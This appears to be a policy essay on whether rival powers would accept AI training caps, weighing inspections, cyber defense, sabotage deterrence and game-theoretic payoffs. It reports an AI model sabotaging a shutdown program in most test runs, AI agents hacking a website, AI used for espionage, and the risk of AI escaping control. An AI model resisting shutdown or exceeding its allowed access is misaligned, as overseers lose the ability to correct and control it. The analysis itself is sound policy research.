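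Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about how the military may use a finished model, not about limits on training, but it is still a bad sign for a treaty. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A government that sees an American company's influence as a threat would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese inspector with the power to refuse a training run. A treaty would, however, give the Pentagon something in return, because it would also restrict China's forces, while Anthropic's conditions would have restricted only American ones.

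Csernatoni answers the argument from sovereignty by pointing out that military AI affects people outside the state that builds it, and that EU governments already coordinate their defense policies, for example through the European Defence Fund. The first point is strong if loss of control is a real possibility, because a model that escaped from one country's laboratory could harm every other country. The second gives little support for a treaty between rivals, because EU members share the fund with allies rather than with rivals such as Russia.

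Defense establishments do sometimes limit themselves. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework for AI in national security that prohibited a short list of uses, including some in the chain of command for firing nuclear weapons. It allowed riskier uses only with extra oversight and required risk assessments before deployment, according to the Atlantic Council. These rules governed use, and Washington could change them on its own. A treaty cap would limit development, and Washington could not lift it alone.

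### Can anyone count AI the way inspectors count missiles?

Dodge and Hochberg call AI arms control a "category error." A missile is a weapon that an inspector can count, but an AI model might draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails or help design a protein, and an inspector would see the same computers each time. Russia similarly argued in the 2017 talks on autonomous weapons that civilian and military developments were hard to tell apart and that new rules should not restrict the civilian benefits.

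This argument works well against rules on use, because nobody could station an inspector beside every military computer to check what each model was doing. A training cap avoids that problem. It limits the amount of computation used to train a model, which an inspector with access to the chips and their records can estimate without knowing what the model is for. Dodge and Hochberg list "GPU-hours," the time that AI chips spend working, among the things over which states compete, and assert that none of them is "amenable to inspections or ceilings." This seems wrong for computing time. A rival may have trouble finding hidden chips or gaining access to a military site, but computing time itself is easy to measure.

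Other parts of AI capability are much harder to limit. A finished model is a file, and a spy who copies it gives a rival its abilities without a new training run. Skilled engineers carry their knowledge with them. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun deploying frontier models tuned for military work. Some tuning of this kind would fall below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. A cap would therefore slow the growth of military capability, but it would not fix that capability at a known level, which a limit on missiles roughly does.

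A cap on general-purpose models would also give up medical, scientific and commercial benefits, whereas an agreement to have fewer missiles takes nothing from hospitals or factories. Dodge and Hochberg think that a state will need its own cutting-edge AI to be a great power, for economic as well as military reasons. A finance ministry might therefore join the defense ministry in opposing a cap. Advocates can answer that a draft like that of Scher and colleagues would keep the best existing models available, but members would still lose whatever better models would have added.

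Dodge and Hochberg also draw a warning from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programs. They direct the warning at international bodies that would share AI, such as one that China proposed in 2025. It would also apply to an international laboratory like MAGIC, but it is a weaker argument against a plain cap, which doesn't require anyone to share a model.

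### Would a cap weaken cyber defense?

The strongest practical objection to a cap is probably that armed forces need advanced AI to protect themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Senior National Security Agency officials argued that they would find it much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems without Mythos, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance*. The agency kept permission to use the model even while the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain.

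Attackers use AI as well. Dodge and Hochberg describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. The group broke into roughly four of them. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. If an enemy might have a better model next year, a defense ministry that stops training its own puts its networks at risk.

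How much a cap would hurt defenders depends on its terms. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the National Security Agency could keep using Mythos to search for flaws. If every member complied, their attackers would not get better models either. Miotti's 2023 draft also bans possession, which could take a tool like Mythos from defenders, so the objection that a cap hurts them is much stronger against that version.

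Even under the milder draft, criminals and states outside the treaty might keep improving their models, and a member that cheated could attack networks whose defenders had stopped improving theirs. Advocates could propose allowing larger training runs for cyber defense, but that would let each side train the cyberweapons that the other fears, because the same model can find flaws to fix or to exploit. American officials were testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks while others used it to patch the Pentagon's own. China would have no reason to treat such a model as purely defensive.

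### Do the rivals want incompatible things?

Some opponents of arms control think that conflicting goals are a more basic obstacle than cheating. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it with one that suits them better. He argues that they won't accept meaningful limits on their military buildups because the buildups serve that goal. He quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other," and regards treaties as an attempt to treat a symptom of that mistrust.

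Trachtenberg is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, but his argument also applies to AI if a more capable model would help China or Russia pursue its aims. Models that plan operations or break into networks clearly would. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would not help any government change the international order, so even governments with opposite goals could agree not to build one. How far Trachtenberg's argument applies therefore depends on how capable leaders think AI can become before they lose control of it.

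Dodge and Hochberg add that China, which is behind in advanced AI models and in the hardware to run them, would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. Yet Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, in the Carnegie Endowment's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report official pushback in China against the American executives' call for a slowdown. They found that Chinese technology and policy specialists were skeptical but did not reject the idea outright. Chinese officials have an obvious reason to be suspicious, since a cap that let everyone keep existing models would preserve America's lead.

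American hawks thus suspect a cap would help China catch up, while Chinese officials may suspect it would keep China behind. They can't both be right about a cap that everyone obeyed, but each could reject the same text as a trick by the other. A government that distrusts its rival may also treat the rival's support for a treaty as a reason to oppose it.

The *National Defense Strategy* is less pessimistic than either Trachtenberg or Dodge and Hochberg. It says a "decent peace" that China could also accept is possible, and promises to seek more communication between the American and Chinese militaries. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss the idea of such a peace as empty. Their distrust of China therefore goes further than official American policy, at least as the Pentagon states it publicly.

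### Do officials fear their own AI?

Safety advocates' main claim is that a military could lose control of a model it had built itself, and none of these reasons addresses it. Trump dismisses this fear, saying people will keep control of advanced AI, according to Népszava. Hegseth considers it a smaller danger than falling behind, and instructs the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Decoder reports that a later strategy for warships and Marine Corps units adopts the same judgment and calls for AI agents that keep working on ships when an enemy has cut off communications.

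Hegseth was writing about how quickly to put AI into service. His judgment may be reasonable for a model that sometimes missorts supply orders, but it is much harder to defend for a model that could escape, and the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, objected in September that runaway AI could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's. He said the department can be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided its responsibility to assess this one, Népszava reports.

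Dodge and Hochberg take the danger more seriously than Trump does. They describe a test in which Palisade Research, a safety group, tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model. The model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI is beginning to protect itself, and that controlling the spread of the most capable models is "incredibly important." Yet they recommend that the United States deny those models to its adversaries and build its own as quickly as possible, which would not prevent an American model from resisting shutdown.

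## How much does refusal depend on the belief that advanced AI would win wars?

Refusal depends a great deal on the belief that advanced AI would win wars, but also on whether a government thinks it could control the AI. A government that expects advanced AI to be decisive and controllable has the strongest reason to refuse a training cap. One that expects it to be decisive but uncontrollable has good reason to want everyone to stop, itself included. As of 2026, there is strong evidence that AI is useful in war, but much weaker evidence that it could be decisive.

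### Do states keep the weapons that work?

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and concludes that a state's desire to limit a weapon depends on how useful and how horrible it thinks the weapon is. Horror includes harm to civilians and to political stability, but usefulness counts most. Most states have given up using chemical weapons, but nuclear powers keep nuclear weapons, which are more horrible, because nothing else is as effective.

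Gas still has some military value, because the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slow them down and worsen their aim. States mostly gave it up anyway, because of the suffering it caused and because enemies could retaliate with gas. States can therefore give up a weapon of some value, but very rarely one they consider decisive.

Whether states will accept limits on new weapons is harder to predict. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state may hesitate to give up a capability before it knows what it is worth, but no army depends on the capability yet. Both points apply to a cap on models that nobody has trained. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that AI's economic uses reinforce the military reasons to develop it, which was hardly true of nuclear weapons.

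### How might AI prove decisive?

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state defeat or coerce its rivals without unacceptable losses. To have one over a nuclear power, a state would have to disable its rival's nuclear forces before they fired, or shoot down nearly everything they launched. Otherwise, the rival could lose on the battlefield and still destroy the winner's cities.

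*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how believers think advanced AI could win wars. Cyberattacks might completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays the paper cites, thinks a lead of only months could be enough to win.

The political scientist James Fearon gives the most detailed rebuttal, in a collection of papers commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organization RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). His example is North Korea. It has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. He argues that AI would not change this, even if it made one country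 vastly richer than its rivals.

Cyber operations are the route with the strongest recent evidence, because the Mythos model reportedly broke into classified American systems. Before that, Fearon argued that states could isolate their nuclear command systems more rigorously from other networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. Disabling communications would also work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes. The Mythos result makes his confidence in isolated networks look less justified, but breaking into classified systems falls far short of stopping every submarine captain from firing. Cyberattacks could matter more in a conventional war, for example by blinding American forces in the first days of a fight over Taiwan.

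AI could combine data from many sensors to locate the submarines and mobile missiles that now survive by hiding. The attacker would then have to destroy almost all of them at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse realistically. The defender could respond with cheap decoys, or even move missile submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. Fearon concludes that no leader could be confident of success, which seems right. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

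Fearon is even more doubtful about a perfect missile defense. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that doubted its missiles would get through could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop.

**Faster command and mass autonomous forces.** In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described a future in which thousands of networked drones attack from several directions and adjust to the enemy faster than any human commander could. He expects this to take decades. In Ukraine, drones changed the war a great deal without letting either side win it. Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not work together. Drones seemed to make the front more static, because neither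 army could gather troops for an assault without being seen. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on drone boats and neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet, sinking or damaging warships worth hundreds of millions.

**Faster weapons research** would strengthen all the other routes. If AI improves the next generation of AI, a small lead could grow quickly. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts expect superintelligent AI as soon as 2027. But before a new weapon could enter service, a country would still have to build factories, organize supplies and teach soldiers to use it. Fearon therefore suspects that whichever country used AI to reform its arms industry would see the largest military effects.

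A country may also lose its research lead through copying or theft. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can reproduce the abilities of released American models without breaking into Pentagon systems, by training their own models on the American models' answers (distillation). This would work less well against a model that its owner kept secret, but a rival might steal that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing a model. They also doubt that being one step ahead would be enough, because if AI improves gradually, the leader might need to be many steps ahead before its rivals were helpless.

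Nobody has shown that AI could disarm a nuclear power, and there are good reasons to think doing so would be extremely difficult. Superintelligence is harder to judge. Fearon doubts the value of defining something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but their point does little to help a defense ministry estimate how likely the threat is. Countries without nuclear weapons have more to worry about, because Fearon's main argument does not apply to them.

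### Four beliefs about advanced AI

A government's view of a cap should depend on whether it expects the AI being limited to be decisive in war and whether it expects to control that AI. The table covers only caps that would also bind the government's rivals.

| The government believes AI would be | Likely attitude to a cap |
|---|---|
| Decisive and controllable | Refuse, unless almost certain that no rival could cheat |
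| Decisive but uncontrollable | Accept, and insist on strict inspections |
| Useful but not decisive, and controllable | Probably refuse, for lack of a good reason to give up a useful tool |
| Neither decisive nor controllable | Accept, and perhaps stop even if rivals don't |

A government that doubts AI's military value will therefore accept a cap only if it also sees some danger that the cap would prevent. But if Fearon is right, a nuclear power could at least take the risk of accepting one, because its nuclear weapons would still deter an attack if a rival cheated and built a better model.

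A treaty would be hardest to secure if governments believed that advanced AI would be both decisive in war and controllable. Each government would badly want to build it and would greatly fear a rival building it first. Cheating could bring a decisive military advantage, so each would have the strongest motive to cheat and the most to lose by trusting its rivals.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

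*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence makes no sense even if we accept the two premises that usually motivate it: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper concludes from these premises that the leading state would face three dangers.

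The first is war, because a rival that expected a decisive defeat would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers. In one war game about an AI race, the states that fell behind regularly ended up fighting. A rival that could steal the research might not need to attack, but then the leader would lose its lead. Secrecy might prevent both attack and theft, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide.

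The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise makes this more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. AI that improved slowly would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability. Such a leap would also leave researchers little time to work out how to control the system.

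The few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence would gain as much power at home as their country gained abroad. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could make a coup in Washington much easier.

This argument for a treaty depends most on the link between speed and control. If whatever makes AI decisive also makes it hard to control, governments should rarely face the hard case, in which AI is both decisive and controllable. But the link is only a tendency, because a state that was far enough ahead could slow down near the end and use some of its lead to work on safety. To do so, it would have to trust its estimate of how far behind the others were.

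The argument also applies only to racing to superintelligence. A ministry that just wants somewhat better models for planning and intelligence analysis could agree with all of it and still reject training limits. Katzke and Futerman accept this, since they think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail and want one aimed at superintelligence projects. Their reasoning supports a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP less well than one set just below the dangerous level, if anyone could find that level.

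### What if control turns out to be easy?

An example from Katzke and Futerman helps show how a treaty would be affected if superintelligence were easy to control. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. An American government concerned only with survival would go ahead, but it would prefer a treaty that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

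If a superintelligence is easy to control, and the chance of losing control is only 1%, the treaty would have to keep the chance of successful Chinese cheating below 1%, which is probably more than inspectors could promise. The actual requirement would be even stricter, because this example ignores what the United States would gain from owning a superintelligence.

The danger of war would make the requirement for a treaty less strict. If building the system also carried a 5% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead would be about 6%, and a treaty would only have to be less risky than that. If the system is easy to control, then, the case for a treaty depends largely on how likely a rival is to attack.

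Rendall and colleagues doubt that the risk of attack is high at present, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computing that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why a government might then attack, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. The government might fear that the United States would use its advantage to end the country's independence.

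The danger of concentrated power also remains if superintelligence is easy to control, and may even grow, because a system that obeyed its operators perfectly would obey them in a coup. This is a strong argument for legislators and citizens, but it may have less effect on the leaders who would give the orders, especially in a country such as China where power is already concentrated. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore still applies if control is easy, but it is weaker and depends on what a rival would do and who makes the decision.

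### Could faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks slow development could be more dangerous than fast development. She argues that rivals go to war because they misjudge each other, and that this is most likely in the years before human-level AI, or AGI, arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else has. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI itself might ease tensions by helping leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

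If Kreps is right, a training cap could do harm by prolonging the dangerous period. But her argument assumes that governments can tell roughly how advanced their rivals' AI is from published tests and the amount of computing power those rivals use. A cap with inspections would provide more of that information than a race would, so her objection is much stronger against a pause that nobody can check.

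Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps in the same collection. He argues that speed is itself a danger because it makes developers cut corners, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts that Croxton reported are much closer to Brundage's and leave less time for the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

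### What do officials believe?

Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection, points out that leaders act on what they expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that an American model was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack it. They might instead let the Americans develop the technology first and then copy it.

American officials talk as if AI were decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Officials' use of the words "super intelligence" does not show whether they take the idea seriously, because federal agencies now use the term for AI in general. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational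 than accurate.

Spending may be a better guide. Scharre told Rodriguez in 2025 that AI took up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. That looks low for something officials expect to decide the next war, even given that companies pay to develop most of the models. The evidence for a race is thin in China, too. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that Beijing did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

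Many officials therefore probably see AI as a very useful tool that they can control, and haven't thought much about superintelligence. Their refusal may be less firm than their speeches suggest, but trying to persuade them could backfire. An official who became convinced of superintelligence's power before its danger would want to build it, and would then be harder to persuade to accept limits.

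### What evidence would change their minds?

Officials would have more reason to think AI would be decisive in war if it tracked their missile submarines in exercises, broke into an isolated nuclear command system, or took a new weapon from design to mass production in months. They would have less reason if the submarines stayed hidden, or if rivals kept matching each new model soon after it appeared. The most persuasive evidence that AI is hard to control would probably be a military model that defied its operators during a trial, despite every precaution. That would be harder to dismiss than the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which a general could blame on a careless company.

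Rivals might still draw different conclusions, because no navy would announce that it had learned to find the other side's submarines. Software is also hard to compare from outside, and Scharre thinks it may take a war to discover whose drone software is better.

Evidence about control may also come too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody can settle how hard very capable AI is to control until it exists. Scharre and Lamberth say that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them. A government that waited for similar proof about superintelligence would have to let somebody build it first.

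## When would mutual restraint serve rival powers better than racing?

Governments may not get proof of the danger until it is too late, so they would have to decide on a limit by guessing how likely a catastrophe is. If two rivals thought a race was quite likely to end in catastrophe, both would do better by holding back, provided each could be fairly sure the other was doing the same. If they thought catastrophe was unlikely, each would be tempted to cheat, and only a good chance of getting caught would deter them.

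A deal to restrain AI training rests on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each rival could suffer grave harm and neither can escape the danger alone. The deal would also have to be reciprocal, with each state accepting the limit only because, and only while, its rival keeps the same or an equivalent one. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when such a deal would hold.

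### A game with two states

Suppose two equally advanced states must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. These values are invented for illustration:

- Winning the race is worth 100, and losing it to the rival costs 100.
- A catastrophe costs each state 1,000, whoever causes it.
- If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0.
- If both race, each is equally likely to win.
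- Any race, even by one state alone, ends in catastrophe with probability *p*.

A state that races alone gets 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average, which is negative if *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each gets −1,000*p*. A state that holds back while its rival races gets −100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*.

| What the state and its rival do | Payoff at *p* = 5% | Payoff at *p* = 15% |
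|---|---|---|
| The state races alone | 45 | −65 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −50 | −150 |
| The rival races alone | −145 | −235 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −50, although both would get 0 if they held back. At 15% it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. A state that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, since racing alone would yield −65. But if it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because the catastrophe may happen anyway and racing gives it a chance of winning.

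If there were no shared danger (*p* = 0), an even race would be worth 0 to each state, the same as mutual restraint, and a treaty would gain them only the money saved.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, analyzes nearly the same game. The risk of catastrophe at which the game changes type depends only on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, that risk is about 9%. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who thinks the risk would have to be "well north of 50%" before restraint made sense. That would be true only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good, which is a strange assumption when catastrophe means the destruction of one's own country.

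In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found the same split in a game with different rules. They assume that somebody will certainly build AGI, that even the loser will benefit from it, and that countries choose only between a careful pace and a hasty one. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. Hurrying then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 24. If each country loses less than 24 from the added danger, both hurry. If each loses more, both can settle on the careful pace. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on the choice being between racing and stopping.

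### How much trust would they need?

With the values above, a state in the assurance game should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than (1 − *p*)/(10*p*). At a 10% risk of catastrophe it would have to be 90% sure, at 15% about 57% sure, and at 30% only 23% sure. Governments that were more afraid of AI would therefore need less trust in their rivals. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, so they would presumably meet only the lowest of these thresholds.

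In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This kind of trust is an estimate of what the other side will do and doesn't require goodwill. Wagman's proposed pact would create that confidence through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

Some analysts think states would race even if they expected a catastrophe. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which governments accept a high risk of catastrophe because certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse. In the game, making defeat worse doesn't change the 9% threshold, because a state whose rival is holding back isn't facing defeat. But it greatly raises how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. If defeat counted as a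 loss of 1,000, the same as a catastrophe, a state that saw a 15% risk would need to be 88% sure, instead of 57%. The essay's prediction is therefore plausible for governments that already expect each other to race, but much less so for governments that could check whether their rivals were holding back.

Reassurance would have the opposite effect. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. If that cut the harm from losing from 100 to 20, the trust a rival would need at a 15% risk would fall from 57% to 44%. But a promise about how to use overwhelming power is hard to enforce against whoever has it.

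### How often would a cheat have to get caught?

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, trust isn't enough, because each state would gain by cheating even if it trusted its rival completely. If the honest state discovers cheating with probability *d* and then starts racing too, the cheat gets 45 when it escapes notice and −50 when it doesn't, for an average of 45 − 95*d*. Cheating no longer benefits a state once *d* exceeds about 47%.

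The requirement to catch a cheat half the time depends heavily on the assumptions. If governments put the risk at only 1%, they would have to catch cheats 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the honest state catches up completely after discovering the cheating. At a 5% risk, if the cheat's head start still gave it a 75% chance of winning, its expected payoff after discovery would be −2.5 instead of −50, and the chance of detection would have to exceed about 95%. Inspectors would therefore need to find cheating early, which is harder when a military program is built to be secret.

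The threat to race in return might also weaken over time. Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. If one country hurries, the other hurries in every later round. This threat can keep both careful if they expect many more rounds and would rather both be careful than both hurry. But the game ends when AGI arrives, so a country that expects to build it soon has little to fear from later punishment. A limit would probably be easier to keep while superintelligence seemed far away.

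Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is less hopeful about repetition. The basic game ends with the United States and China sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeating the game made the competition worse, as did adding the prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. The two RAND studies differ on whether repeated dealings help cooperation, but in both, a serious shared danger helps it.

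### Is restraint rational for both states?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But each state controls only its own conduct, and at a 5% risk it would do better by racing while the other held back than under mutual restraint. Their conclusion holds only if both governments see a high enough risk and trust each other enough, or if cheating would probably be caught in time.

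The companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, supports the assumption about cheating. In it, Martin and Kelly argue that developers can work under constraints that others can verify, report on and independently audit. This is believable for a company that lets auditors in, but much harder to believe for a defense ministry that wants to hide a program from a foreign rival. The argument for restraint depends on how well inspections would work in the ministry's case.

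The assumption about beliefs does not fit the current American government. Trump expects people to keep control of advanced AI, which implies a risk far below 9%. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge that the United States and China aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from a chair in ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, makes a more cautious claim than Martin and Kelly. It argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under identifiable conditions, and treats whether those conditions exist now as a separate question.

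### What does the game leave out?

A treaty without inspections requires both governments to be worried about the risk, and each to know that the other is. If Washington put the risk at 5% and Beijing put it at 15%, Washington would want to race whatever Beijing did. Beijing would hold back if it trusted Washington to do the same, but it would have no reason to trust it, so both would race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a recent speech, which is a little evidence of worry in Beijing but weak evidence of what Chinese planners would stake their country's security on.

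Each additional state capable of racing makes restraint riskier for the others. Suppose a government thinks each of four rivals is 85% likely to hold back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four hold back is only 52%. That is below the 57% required at a 15% risk, if the same threshold applies. However, few states could train a frontier model, and the United States and China are well ahead of the rest.

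**Unequal starting points.** If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, a race with a 5% risk would be worth 7 to the United States and −107 to China. Washington would prefer the race to a treaty until it put the risk at about 6%. A Lawfare article similarly argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because a truce preserves the existing balance of power.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, even though the weaker state should be eager for a treaty on these figures. The game leaves this out because it sets the value of mutual restraint at 0 for both sides, while Beijing might see a permanent American lead as a serious loss. Salib concludes that Washington must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

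In the United States, companies make many of the decisions that the game assigns to a government. Their investors would share the profits of winning, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a company might race when its government would rather not. But a company can also be the first to hold back. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading laboratory stop its training runs, move staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody follows.

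The loss from a temporary pause of this kind would be much smaller than the game's −235, which is the payoff for a state that holds back until it has lost. Irving acknowledges that such a plan requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about why others did or didn't stop, which companies rarely do. A government could try the same thing with its military program, but its rival would find it harder to tell that the program had stopped.

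### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers voluntary restraint implausible because militaries want the capabilities that a moratorium would stop. It expects rivals to restrain each other by threat instead. If a state saw its rival making a bid for dominance through superintelligence, it could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb the rival's data centers. Knowing this, neither side would make the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It denies calling for attacks and says it is describing a situation that may soon exist and that governments could make more stable.

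In the game, sabotage would protect the honest state better than racing would, because it would end the race and leave that state with 0 instead of −50. But it might deter cheating less. If sabotage only stopped the cheat's project, the cheat would also end up with 0, no worse off than if it had complied, so it would lose nothing by trying. Sabotage would deter cheating only if it also did the cheat some other harm, such as wrecking its data centers or creating a serious chance of war. At a 5% risk, that extra harm would have to be 50 to deter as well as a threat to race.

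Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubts that threats would be enough. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each, taking the United States as the leader:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (70%).
2. China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%).
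3. The United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage would slow AI development in this way. The figures are guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is likely.

One weak point is that nobody can say exactly which activity should provoke an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas the United States could keep adding chips and lengthening its training runs without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that vague threats can work too, since Russia is deterred even though it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its jets. A country could also use small cyberattacks to signal where its line is before anyone uses missiles.

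*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, raises the more basic objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This seems right about stopping a whole industry by force, but it is less persuasive about a cyberattack on one important training run, which would involve far fewer targets and carry less risk of escalation.

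Military programs would make deterrence by sabotage harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that for such deterrence to work, a laboratory's security must be strong enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to watch and disrupt its work. A defense ministry would try to keep everyone out and could put its computers underground. Compared with an attack on a company's data center, an attack on a military one would also look more like the start of a war.

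Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any deterrence from threats of sabotage to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would keep changing what a state needs to build dangerous AI. They also note that the arrangement would fail if an important decision-maker didn't already believe in it. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a penalty for breaking a treaty than as a substitute for one. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. Delaney also thinks a lasting standoff would depend on each side being able to check the other.

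### Is an AI accident like a nuclear strike?

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on each side being able and willing to strike back after an attack. A state that lost control of its own AI would suffer without anyone deciding to punish it, so in that respect vulnerability to an AI accident could restrain states more reliably than a nuclear threat. But if the accident didn't happen, a state that had held back might have no way to retaliate against the winner. Ash stresses this difference, arguing that building such an AI and "firing" it are the same act.

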